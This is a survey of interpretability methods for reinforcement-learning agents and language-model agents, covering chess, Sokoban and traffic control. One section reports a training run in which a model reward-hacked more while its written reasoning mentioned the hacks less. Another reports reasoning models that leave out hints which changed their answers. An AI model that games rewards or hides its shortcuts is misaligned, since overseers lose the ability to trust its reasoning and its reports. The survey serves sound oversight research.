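Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, divide a Q-value by when the rewards should arrive:

Q(s, a) = E[rₜ] + γE[rₜ₊₁] + γ²E[rₜ₊₂] + … + everything later

The network outputs each term of the Q-value separately. In one example, a drone can fly down to collect four coins worth 1 point each, or up to a treasure chest worth 4. With a discount factor of 0.95, the Q-values are close, at 3.52 for flying down and 3.26 for flying up. The separate terms are 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86 and 0.81 for flying down, and four zeros followed by 3.26 for flying up. Flying down has the higher Q-value only because its rewards start sooner.

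Training moves the first term towards the reward just received, and each later term towards γ times the preceding term for the next state. For instance, the forecast for three steps ahead moves towards γ times the next state's forecast for two steps ahead.

Under the robot's original reward of 10 per delivery, the entire 5.9 for stopping would appear five steps ahead, and the 4.1 for driving on would appear two steps ahead. The 4.1 doesn't show that driving on is risky, because a guaranteed reward of 5 would give the same number as an even chance of 10. If every reward is either 0 or 1, the expected reward at a step equals the probability of getting a reward of 1, so the forecast also shows how confident the network is.

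Towers and colleagues retrained existing Atari networks this way. In the run for which they give final scores, the new networks scored slightly higher than the originals in all three games, for example 399 against 387 in Breakout. Training processed about 10% fewer steps per second. In the submarine game Seaquest, they compared the forecast rewards for firing and for doing nothing. The forecast for doing nothing placed a reward slightly later than the forecast for firing, and after that the two were the same. They infer that an agent that doesn't fire now will probably fire soon afterwards.

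Each extra step needs another set of outputs, and the examples cover only 40 steps ahead in games that can last thousands. Grouping several steps into one output extends the range but makes the timing less precise. The network combines all rewards beyond the last separate step, so the method is least informative about long delays.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) divides rewards by both time and type, which would show the robot's forecast of when each delivery and battery reward will come. *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making* (Towers, 2025) uses a language model to summarise the forecasts for people who don't know reinforcement learning.

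### Simulated futures and whole runs

A simulator can show future states as well as future rewards. In *SPOTting the Future*, Gozlan and Goldman (2026) build a tree of possible future states. From the current state, they sample 100 actions from the policy, count how often each action comes up, and simulate one step for each different action. They repeat this from every new state until the tree is three steps deep. They describe the method, SPOT, as model-agnostic, although it needs a simulator and their case study also uses the critic's value estimates.

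In the case study, a neural network controls the traffic lights at a junction. A stationary vehicle blocks a lane beyond the sensors' range, so the network's input looks normal while a queue builds up undetected. At one decision during the blockage, the network strongly favours keeping the current lights, but SPOT's summary recommends that the operator intervene because another setting leads to less waiting. For the same decision, SHAP shows only which sensor readings influenced the network's choice.

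The comparison is less favourable to SPOT than it looks, because SHAP is designed for a different question and SPOT does not detect the blocked lane either. SPOT can show only the later effects of the blockage, and only if the simulator includes it. A real operator's simulator would not include a breakdown that nobody had noticed. With decisions five seconds apart, the tree covers just 15 seconds. SPOT also simulates each action only once from each state. For the robot with a low battery, a single simulation of driving on would show either a delivery or a dead battery, but not that the two are equally likely. Gozlan and Goldman have not yet tested whether the advice helps operators.

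Clifford, Jay and colleagues (2025) explain complete runs in *Know your Trajectory*. They scored each run by multiplying the HIGHLIGHTS score at each step by an estimate of how close the agent was to its goal, then averaging the results. They used this score to rank runs collected throughout training. In Lunar Lander, the top five runs earned an average reward of 207, against 117 for the top five by HIGHLIGHTS score alone. From the highest-ranked runs, they chose the one with the best outcome. At each of its steps, they forced the agent to take a different action and then let it continue as usual. All the alternatives earned less than the original run.

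This shows that departing from a good run made it worse, which is a useful check on the run. It's less clear that the ranking explains anything, since sorting runs by reward would also find the most successful ones. Clifford and colleagues concede that their method offers less insight into a fully trained agent, whose runs are nearly all equally good. For such agents, they propose finding a few critical states within one run, which is close to what HIGHLIGHTS already does.

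*TREX* finds recurring patterns within runs and estimates how each affects an agent's competing objectives. It cuts the runs into 20-step segments and groups similar ones. It then trains one copy of the agent on all the segments and further copies that each leave out one group. For a simulated running robot that gives equal weight to speed and saving energy, leaving out a group of short, slow hops raised the copy's speed score from 1,781 to 2,387 and lowered its energy score from 2,129 to 1,813. Leaving out a group of long strides had the opposite effect.

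These results describe the copies, which may differ from the original network. For a swimming robot told to favour saving energy, the copy trained on everything scored 69.8 for speed, while the original scored 51.3. Leaving out a group changed the copy's speed score by at most 19.5, about the same as the 18.5-point gap between the copy and the original.

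## Chess concepts in AlphaZero and plans in a Sokoban player

Networks with divided rewards have outputs designed to give forecasts. Most networks have no such outputs, so any evidence that they anticipate events has to come from their hidden activity. Researchers often read this activity with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a concept from the numbers inside a network without changing the network. Two detailed cases are the chess program AlphaZero and an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes.

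### Information that a network holds but does not use

A linear probe computes a weighted sum:

ĉ = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

Here z₁, z₂ and so on are the activities of hidden units. Training chooses the weights w and the constant b so that ĉ matches the concept's true value on labelled examples, and the researchers then test the probe on new ones. They keep the probe simple because a powerful one could compute the concept itself, and its success would then reveal little about the network. For the same reason, they usually train a second probe on the network's raw input for comparison.

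A successful probe shows that information is present, but the network may not use it. For example, the recurrent robot that stops two steps after a red light also stores the signal from three steps ago. A probe could read that signal perfectly, yet changing the stored number would not affect the robot's actions. A probe can also pick up something that merely accompanies the concept. If the light turned red only when a lorry was passing, a probe for lorries would succeed on a robot that detects only the colour of the light.

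Researchers test whether a network uses some information by changing its hidden activity and observing the effect on its output. Networks A and B, the two versions of the delivery robot's policy with identical outputs, both give a 0.7 probability of stopping on a clear road with a low battery. Setting the hidden unit to 0 lowers this probability to 0.1 in network A, where the battery affects the output only through that unit, but changes nothing in network B, where the unit is already at 0.

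Such interventions can put a network into a state that it never enters by itself, where its output means little. For example, with an obstacle and a low battery, setting network B's hidden unit to 0 gives a stopping "probability" of 1.5, because the unit normally cancels an excess.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing against itself. Its network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result. Before each move, a tree search uses the network to examine possible continuations. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) studied the network without the search.

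They defined a concept as any function that computes a number from a position. They took some concepts from the code that Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, uses to evaluate positions, including its scores for material, mobility and king safety. They wrote another 116 themselves, such as whether a pawn is pinned to its king. For every concept, they trained a separate probe at each of the network's 20 layers and at many points in its training, using up to 100,000 positions from human games. Each layer has 16,384 activations, so they penalised large weights to make each probe rely on only a few of them.

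Probes for numerical concepts received an r² score, which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for always guessing the average. Many concepts were hard to read from the input, from the untrained network, and from any layer until about 32,000 of the million training steps. After that, accuracy rose quickly through the early layers and typically levelled off by about layer 10. The longer preprint, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, describes several patterns:

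| Concept | Where and when a probe could read it |
|---|---|
| Stockfish's total score | Began to improve after 16,000 steps; r² above 0.75 after 10 layers from 64,000 steps |
| Whether the opponent threatens checkmate in one move | Accuracy rose throughout the network |
| Stockfish's score for threats | In well-trained networks, best at an early layer and much worse later |
| Stockfish's score for material | Less readable from later layers after 100,000 steps |
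| Number of pawns on the same colour of square as a bishop | Poor even at its best |

The total score is the least surprising of these. It estimates who is winning, and AlphaZero's network is trained to predict who will win, so any strong network should contain something correlated with it. The mate threat is more informative because it depends on a move the opponent has not made yet, which suggests that the network looks at least one move ahead even without the search. The falling scores for threats and material also suggest that the network computes some concepts as steps toward computing others, then discards them or stores them in a form that a weighted sum can't recover.

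The probes' mistakes also suggested that AlphaZero's network looks ahead. McGrath and colleagues picked out the positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score was furthest off. In all 12 where the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did, White could take Black's queen, often in the middle of an exchange. Stockfish can leave such exchanges to its search, which goes deeper when pieces are being traded, but AlphaZero's network may have to account for them itself.

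Part of the study needed only the network's outputs. The researchers predicted the network's estimate of a game's result from the difference between the two players' counts of each kind of piece. The implied piece values approached the conventional ones after about 128,000 training steps. In a similar analysis with Stockfish's scores, material began to matter by 2,000 steps, while king safety, threats and mobility gained substantial weight only from about 32,000. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who took part in the study, compared games between versions of AlphaZero before seeing these results. He judged that its understanding of material was crude at 16,000 steps and solid at 32,000.

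This agreement supports the account of what AlphaZero learned and when, but the probes still show only correlation. McGrath and colleagues explain that a causal test is difficult in chess because changing one concept on the board changes others too. For example, moving a pinned queen out of danger exposes its king to check. Altering the network's hidden activity avoids this problem but may produce a state the network can't process sensibly.

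### Teaching new concepts to grandmasters

Probes for Stockfish's concepts can find only what Stockfish's programmers already knew. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for concepts that nobody had labelled. Their method has five steps:

1. From AlphaZero's own games, take positions where two late versions of its network disagree about the best move.
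2. Run the tree search, and record the continuation it prefers and some weaker ones it rejects.
3. Find a direction in the hidden activity, a list of numbers v with as few non-zero entries as possible, that separates the preferred continuation from the rejected ones.
4. Keep v only if positions that illustrate it can teach an earlier version of the network.
5. Keep v only if activity from AlphaZero's games can reproduce it more accurately than activity from human games can.

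For the third step, write zₜ⁺ for the hidden activity t moves into the preferred continuation and zₜ⁻ for the activity at the same point in a rejected one. The method minimises the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, subject to

v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every t

The dot means multiplying matching entries and summing the results. If the preferred plan avoids something, such as losing a piece, the inequality reverses. As written, the conditions also allow v to be all zeros, so a working version needs a further requirement, such as a minimum margin.

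In the fourth step, the student was the latest version of the network that chose the same move as the teacher in fewer than 20% of the illustrative positions. This requirement eliminated 97.6% of the candidates, and the novelty test removed 27.1% of the rest. The novelty test compares AlphaZero's games with recorded human games, so it can't show that a concept is unknown to grandmasters, who may understand ideas that rarely appear in recorded games.

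In the longer preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) found directions for known strategic themes and mixed them into the network's hidden activity while it solved puzzles on those themes. With this intervention, the network chose the right move more often, especially when the directions had done well on test positions. This is evidence that AlphaZero uses directions of this kind, but the experiment covered known themes, not the new concepts.

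Four leading grandmasters then solved puzzles based on the new concepts, studied AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles, and tried other puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

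The grandmasters' combined score rose from 25% to 47%. In one puzzle, the grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first put it on g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The advanced pawn weakened Black's king, which made a queen sacrifice work a few moves later. Without the pawn on h6, the sacrifice would have lost. The grandmaster who studied this concept improved from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

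Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because whole-number changes with this average and this split of gains and losses would give at least 0.3, so the improvement is less certain than it appears. The study also had no comparison group that practised on unrelated positions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the new puzzles may have been easier, and that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for counterintuitive moves.

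The grandmasters saw only examples of each concept, not its name or a description. The researchers wrote their own descriptions of some concepts and concede that these may not capture everything the directions represent.

### Planned moves in Sokoban

In Sokoban, an agent pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. It can't pull them, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Networks called DRC agents play the game well without a built-in model of it, and they solve more puzzles when given extra computing time before the first move. This behaviour suggests planning, but learned rules of thumb could also produce it.

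Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for evidence of planning inside one of these networks. They counted the network as planning only if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result. The network has three recurrent layers and updates them three times before each move, with each update called a tick. Each layer's hidden state has the same layout as the board, with 32 numbers for each of the 64 squares.

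They therefore trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The possible answers were up, down, left, right or never. A probe for one square had just 160 weights, 32 for each answer. The labels came from what the agent did later in the episode.

Most squares have the label "never", so a probe that always gave this answer would have high accuracy. Bush and colleagues therefore used F1 scores, which are high only if a probe finds most squares with a given label and is usually right when it assigns that label. At the second layer, the box probes scored between 0.91 and 0.93 for the four directions. Probes given only the contents of the same square scored 0 for three directions and 0.31 for the fourth. With a 3 × 3 patch as input, probes scored about 0.93 on the network's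 activity and about 0.41 on the board. Evidently the network, rather than the probe, had computed where the boxes would go.

Bush and colleagues also made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 ticks to compute before moving. The probes became more accurate over these ticks, which they interpret as the plan getting better. However, probe accuracy measures how closely the plan matches what the agent later does, so it would also be high for an agent that settled on a bad plan and followed it. Their measurements during training provide better evidence, because the agent began to solve extra puzzles after a pause at about the same stage as the probes became able to read its plans.

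Pictures of the decoded plans show routes growing forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, several at a time. In one level, the plan at first sent a box down a short corridor, where the box would have blocked the agent's way. Over the following ticks, the network replaced this route with a longer one that worked. The researchers designed these levels to make plans easy to see, so the examples illustrate how the network can plan but not how often it plans this way.

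### Changing the plan

To test whether the agent follows these plans, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and 200 with a short and a long route for one box. The agent normally takes the short route. Each probe has 32 weights for each answer, and adding an answer's weights to a square's hidden activity should make the network represent that answer there. They added the weights for "never" along the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted a trial as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the test with the weights of untrained, random probes.

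| Layer | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The comparison with random probes is important because disturbing the short route in almost any way seems to divert the agent fairly often. The random probes also varied greatly in their success. Compared with them, the box result is modest at layer 1 and strong at layer 3. The box probes were more accurate at layer 2 than at layer 3, but changing layer 3 affected the agent more, so the layer with the most accurate probes is not necessarily the one where a change has the most effect.

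In an earlier study of a DRC network, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) also found a plan that affects the agent's behaviour and predicts its actions about 50 steps ahead. At the start of some levels, the agent walked in circles, which gave it extra time to compute. The study found that training rewarded this habit.

### How the network builds a plan

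Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network through the computations its parts carry out. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) does this for much of a DRC network. Each layer's hidden state has 32 channels, each holding one number per square. The researchers inspected all 96 channels and found that many can be interpreted without a probe. For example, a high value in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right.

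They labelled 59 channels as carrying paths and 16 as carrying the next action or the positions of objects, and left 21 unlabelled. Erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%. The other 37 channels therefore contribute to planning, but less than the path channels do.

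The network builds its paths with kernels, small sets of weights that compute a square's new value from the squares around it. Take an idealised corridor of five squares with a box on square 1 and a target on square 5:

1. Kernels that detect objects activate the "right" channel on square 1, where the box is, and on square 4, from which a push to the right would reach the target.
2. A forward kernel extends the path from square 1 to square 2, and a backward kernel extends it from square 4 to square 3.
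3. The two pieces now form a complete plan to push the box right from squares 1, 2, 3 and 4.

A wall on square 3 would give the channel a negative value there. The same kernels would spread that value back along the path and erase the path, leaving room for another route. When there are two possible routes for a box, connections between the direction channels let the stronger route suppress the weaker one. After the researchers removed the connections between "down" and "right" in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active.

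The direct reading also gave better control than probes. Changing the box channels made the network take a different action that the researchers had chosen in 86.3% of trials, compared with 82.5% using a box probe. For the agent's own movements, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the earlier probes gave weight to channels that were only correlated with the plan.

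They also argue that the network is a mesa-optimiser, a learned system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. The evidence for an internal search is good. Their suggestion that the path channels amount to a value function is more doubtful, because the channels don't represent the length of a plan even though each step reduces the agent's reward by 0.1.

### Beyond inputs and outputs

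Sokoban has no randomness, so running the agent in a simulator is enough to find out where the boxes will go. But if two networks always act alike, as A and B do, only an internal method can show that one of them stores a plan and the other does not. The Sokoban network's moves also gave no sign that it had considered the corridor route and dropped it.

Knowing the mechanism lets researchers predict how a network will behave in unfamiliar situations. Judged by its outputs alone, the DRC agent seems to prefer short routes. Taufeeque and colleagues found that it usually chooses a short route because the route's two ends meet first, and they used this finding to make the agent take the longer of two routes. They also reasoned that paths fade on large boards because the extension kernels are too weak. Multiplying those kernels by 1.4 let a network trained on 10 × 10 boards solve a 40 × 40 level.

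These successes are stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy, because the explanation could have failed the test. However, they do not fully explain the network, and Taufeeque and colleagues describe their work as partial. Success on one large level also does not show how often the change would help.

### Labour, chosen concepts and one architecture

The most obvious drawback is labour. McGrath and colleagues had to program 116 concepts, and Taufeeque and colleagues examined every channel of a fairly small network by hand. Taufeeque's group partly automated this work by labelling channels according to how well each one predicts later movements, and this simple method gave similar results on four more networks with the same architecture. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) turns the Sokoban findings into a checklist, with items such as plans that extend from both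 boxes and targets, apparently for judging whether AI agents can rediscover them. If agents can, labour will be a weaker objection, though someone will still have to check the results.

A second objection is that probes can detect only the concepts researchers think to test for. When Bush and colleagues tried the same method on a small version of Pac-Man, they found little sign of the movement concept that had worked for the Sokoban agent, and had to experiment before finding a related one that probes could read. McGrath and colleagues note that their chess concepts mostly describe the earlier layers of AlphaZero and that much in the later layers remains unexplained. A failed probe also doesn't prove that a concept is absent, since the network may store it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

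Schut and colleagues answer this objection by extracting concepts without labels, and Taufeeque and colleagues by reading channels directly. Both approaches still need human judgement, but at a later stage, when someone has to recognise what a channel does or say what a new chess concept means. This can be hard, as 21 channels and several grandmasters' puzzles show.

The third drawback is that results may hold for only one architecture. The DRC network's hidden state is laid out like the board, which makes it unusually suitable for square-by-square probes. Bush and colleagues address this concern with preliminary results on DRC networks of other sizes and on a network of 24 blocks with no recurrence. In that network, the box plans became more accurate over roughly the first ten layers, so the layers may have served the same purpose as ticks. However, all of these networks process a grid with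 kernels, and Bush and colleagues leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. They expect that networks controlling simulated robots will often lack such a spatial layout, so researchers would have to probe a whole layer at once.

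## Written reasoning and internal activity of language-model agents

Researchers cannot probe a language model's hidden activity square by square, because it has no layout like a Sokoban board. But a language-model agent often writes down its reasoning before it acts. This gives people an explanation without any probe, though it is hard to find out whether the explanation is true.

### The text so far as the state

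A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its weights stay fixed while it works, so its probabilities for the next token depend only on the text so far: the instructions, the user's messages, the results of earlier tool calls, and the model's own earlier output. This text is the policy's state. Writing a token is an action, and adding that token to the text gives the next state.

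People usually ask about larger actions, such as why an airline agent cancelled a booking. A tool call like this is a string of tokens w₁, w₂, …, wₙ, and its probability in state s is a product:

P(call) = p(w₁ | s) × p(w₂ | s, w₁) × … × p(wₙ | s, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Outside software then carries out the call and adds the result to the text. The agent receives only what the software returns, so a flight can sell out without changing the agent's state.

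An agent may decide on a tool call well before making it. If it has just written "I should cancel this booking", the call is almost certain to follow, so an explanation has to start with that sentence or earlier. Runs can also be long. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) gives typical lengths of 5 to 30 actions for tasks such as customer service and 50 to 500 or more for software engineering, and a single action can take many tokens.

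### Which earlier techniques carry over

| Technique | What it needs | With a language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| HIGHLIGHTS, SARFA, VIPER's weighting | Q-values | The model normally outputs only token probabilities |
| Shapley values, copied trees | The same features in every state | The text grows, and its contents differ from run to run |
| SPOT, Shapley values for outcomes | A simulator or plenty of recorded experience | Replays are expensive, and a live website can't be reset |
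| Finite-state machines from logs | Records of runs | Works, but only for broad types of action |
| Probes and interventions | Hidden activity | Works if the weights are available |

VIPER's substitute for Q-values, the logarithm of each action's probability, does not help much with language models. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens or more, and nearly all of them are absurd at any given point, so the gap between the most and least probable token is huge at every step and does not show which steps are important. Equivalent wordings also split the probability between them, so a token can have a low probability without being a bad choice.

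Researchers can more easily work around the lack of a fixed feature list by treating whole passages as features, such as the user's request or the last tool result, and deleting or garbling them one at a time. But agents often copy information from one passage to another. Deleting one copy then has no effect, just as switching off the robot's low-battery feature has no effect when there is also an obstacle.

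### Testing what the agent writes

Calderon and Reichart classify written reasoning as model-specific, which makes sense because only a network that produces text can provide it. However, reading it requires no access to the weights. It also passes the identical-outputs test for model-agnostic methods, because two agents that always write the same text and take the same actions give the same explanations.

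A language model's written reasoning becomes part of the state for its later decisions, unlike a saliency map or a copied tree. Suppose a language model controls the delivery robot and writes, "There is an obstacle ahead, so I will stop." A researcher can change this to "The road is clear" and let the model continue. If the robot still stops, the sentence did not determine the action. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes similar experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut short the reasoning of Claude models or added mistakes to it. The effect on the answers varied substantially between tasks.

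A different kind of test checks whether the reasoning leaves out a known cause. Young applied one to 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights:

1. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions.
2. It answered each question six more times, each time with a different kind of hint in the prompt, such as an answer suggested by the user.
3. A hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases, or about 29% of the hinted runs. For these, a text search and a panel of language models judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint.

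The reasoning acknowledged the hint in anywhere from 39.7% of cases, for Seed-1.6-Flash, to 89.9%, for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Chen and colleagues, who devised the six kinds of hint, had found lower rates in 2025, which Young reports as 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Small differences between models therefore mean little, although the gap between 40% and 90% is too large to dismiss. The test also covers only one planted cause, the hint, so a model that acknowledges it may still misdescribe the rest of its reasoning. In addition, a multiple-choice question is much simpler than an agent's run.

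Someone who reads only a model's final answer will usually not learn about the hint. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it in their answers. A simpler possibility is that a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning.

### When training penalises the reasoning

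Training can make written reasoning less faithful. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. A shortcut, or reward hack, earns reward without doing the task as intended. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent during training, but signs of hacking in the model's solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

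If the 26% increase reflects the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number that the reasoning didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run, after Google removed the reasoning from view, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, but not that it caused the extra hacking. The run was also small and not part of any production model.

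The penalty mostly changed how the model wrote, so anyone who judged the training by the reasoning would have thought it was going well. At the end, the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks in its reasoning. The reasoning remained useful for finding hacks, but the absence of any mention had become much weaker evidence that there were none.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku plans a rhyme

A language model's description of its own method can also be wrong when there is no apparent reason to hide the method. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and then to explain how it got 95. The model described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. But its internal activity showed that one pathway estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit, and the model combined the two. Both methods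 give 95, so the researchers had to look inside the network to tell which one it used. The model gave its explanation after the answer, so this example doesn't test reasoning written beforehand.

They did this with a cross-layer transcoder, a second network trained to reproduce the work of the model's neurons using 30 million units called features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to a recognisable concept. For each prompt, the researchers take these steps:

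1. Run the prompt with features in place of neurons. Keep the original attention patterns, which control how information moves between tokens, and add error terms for whatever the features fail to reproduce.
2. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output.
3. Discard minor contributions and group related features by hand. The result is called an attribution graph.
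4. Suppress or activate groups of features in the original model, and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

In one experiment, researchers gave a language model a line ending in "grab it", and it completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to choose a rhyme only when it reached the last word. The "rabbit" features also contributed to the model's choice of the word "like", which sets up the comparison.

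To test this, the researchers suppressed the planned words and activated others. After a line about moonlight, activating "green" at the line break changed the next line from "Illuminating the peaceful night" to "Upon the meadow's verdant green". Across 25 poems, the line ended with the activated word 70% of the time. In one example, they tried the intervention at different tokens, and it worked only at the line break.

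This is strong evidence that the model sometimes chooses a destination and writes towards it. It does not show that the model compares candidates by predicting their consequences, which Bush and colleagues required before counting their Sokoban network as planning. The plan also covers only one line of verse, which is very short compared with an agent's run.

Lindsey and colleagues report several limits of their method. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated, and they gained satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The features only approximate the original network, and the graphs do not explain attention patterns. When the model is asked for the opposite of "small", one crucial step seems to work by changing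 those patterns, so the graph omits it. Some interventions also have to be unnaturally strong. To make the model give a synonym instead of an opposite, the researchers had to set the synonym features to six times their usual activity.

Not all models plan rhymes this way. Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?*, could read the upcoming rhyme from hidden activity at the line break in three families of models, but found that only Gemma-3-27B relied on that activity. *What's the plan?* reports that steering, or adding a chosen direction to the hidden activity, can change the rhyme in many models. These findings are compatible, because steering a model towards a word does not show that it would plan one without steering. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* counts something as a plan only if it influences both the planned word and the text leading up to it. By this standard, even large models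 seldom plan far ahead in couplets.

### Are single neurons readable after all?

Lindsey and colleagues trained a replacement network because they considered individual neurons too hard to interpret. A neuron typically seemed to respond to several unrelated things, supposedly because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons. A textbook chapter in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still teaches that single neurons are poor units of interpretation.

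In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this view rested on misread evidence and weak tools. A neuron can have one job when its activity is positive and another when it is negative, so Cammarata counts these two sides, called poles, separately. Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. These figures depend on how much weak activity is included and what counts as one job, and Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

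In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) offer a reason why neurons looked so confusing. Researchers had mostly studied what activates a neuron, whereas Shone and Dunlap also examined what it adds to the model's output. One neuron responds both to a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and to one about the author of a Gospel. The inputs are unrelated, but the neuron promotes the word "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less, though it could still add different concepts on different occasions.

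A convincing description of a neuron still needs to be checked. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that attributions, probes and even causal analyses can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, includes random directions as a baseline, which is the right kind of check.

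An explanation can also be long even when every neuron is readable. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model needs for each token to keep its predictions almost unchanged. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose about twentyfold. Someone who could read every neuron would still have to read many of them for each token, and an agent may write thousands of tokens in a run.

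The main practical advantage of neurons is that they are already part of the model, so they require no second network. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that selected neurons steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods, but usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### Following an agent over many steps

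Work on agents has so far relied mostly on probes. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) studies a language model that moves through a grid towards a goal. Probes could recover a coarse map of the grid and multi-step plans from the model's hidden activity, and its actions were broadly consistent with the map. After the model reasoned in writing, its activity contained less information about the map and more about the next action, so a probe's results depend on whether researchers apply it before or after the reasoning. *From Actions to Understanding* (2026) compares probes at different layers and time steps in agents doing simulated science experiments and household tasks, such as putting a clean mug in a cabinet.

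Other researchers study the decision to use a tool. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) trained probes on two models to predict, before any call, whether the agent needed a tool and how risky the call would be. Removing the features the probes relied on changed their predictions, but the study did not test whether it changed the agent's behaviour. The probes may still be useful as a warning even if the agent does not use the information they detect. By contrast, *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) intervenes on hidden activity to test whether the request, the task and the tool definitions affect the decision through a shared internal direction.

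In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed attempt to explain a realistic failure. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct tasks on live websites, with a list of the available actions at each step. In 32.6% of 2,071 actions, the model chose something that was not on the list. For example, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on a car dealer's site, it tried to type into an unlisted search box instead of clicking the available "Shop" link.

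A probe could predict these errors before the model had written any of its response. It would rank a randomly chosen error above a randomly chosen valid action 80% of the time. Steering against the probe's direction corrected 85% of the errors and disrupted 7% of the valid actions. If those rates held for all the actions, and every disrupted action became an error, the error rate would fall from 32.6% to about 10%.

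An ordinary program could catch the same errors by checking each action against the list, so the probe is mainly useful as evidence about when the model goes wrong. That evidence is fragile, because steering lost much of its effect after a minor change in how the prompt listed the actions. The direction seems to depend partly on the prompt's format, not only on the error.

Aghzal and colleagues then looked for the parts of the network that caused the errors. Their best intervention on particular components amplified attention in one layer and weakened neurons in three layers. It corrected only 8.9% of the errors and disrupted 2.4% of the valid actions, which would lower the overall error rate by about one percentage point. Features from existing sparse autoencoders did not explain the errors either.

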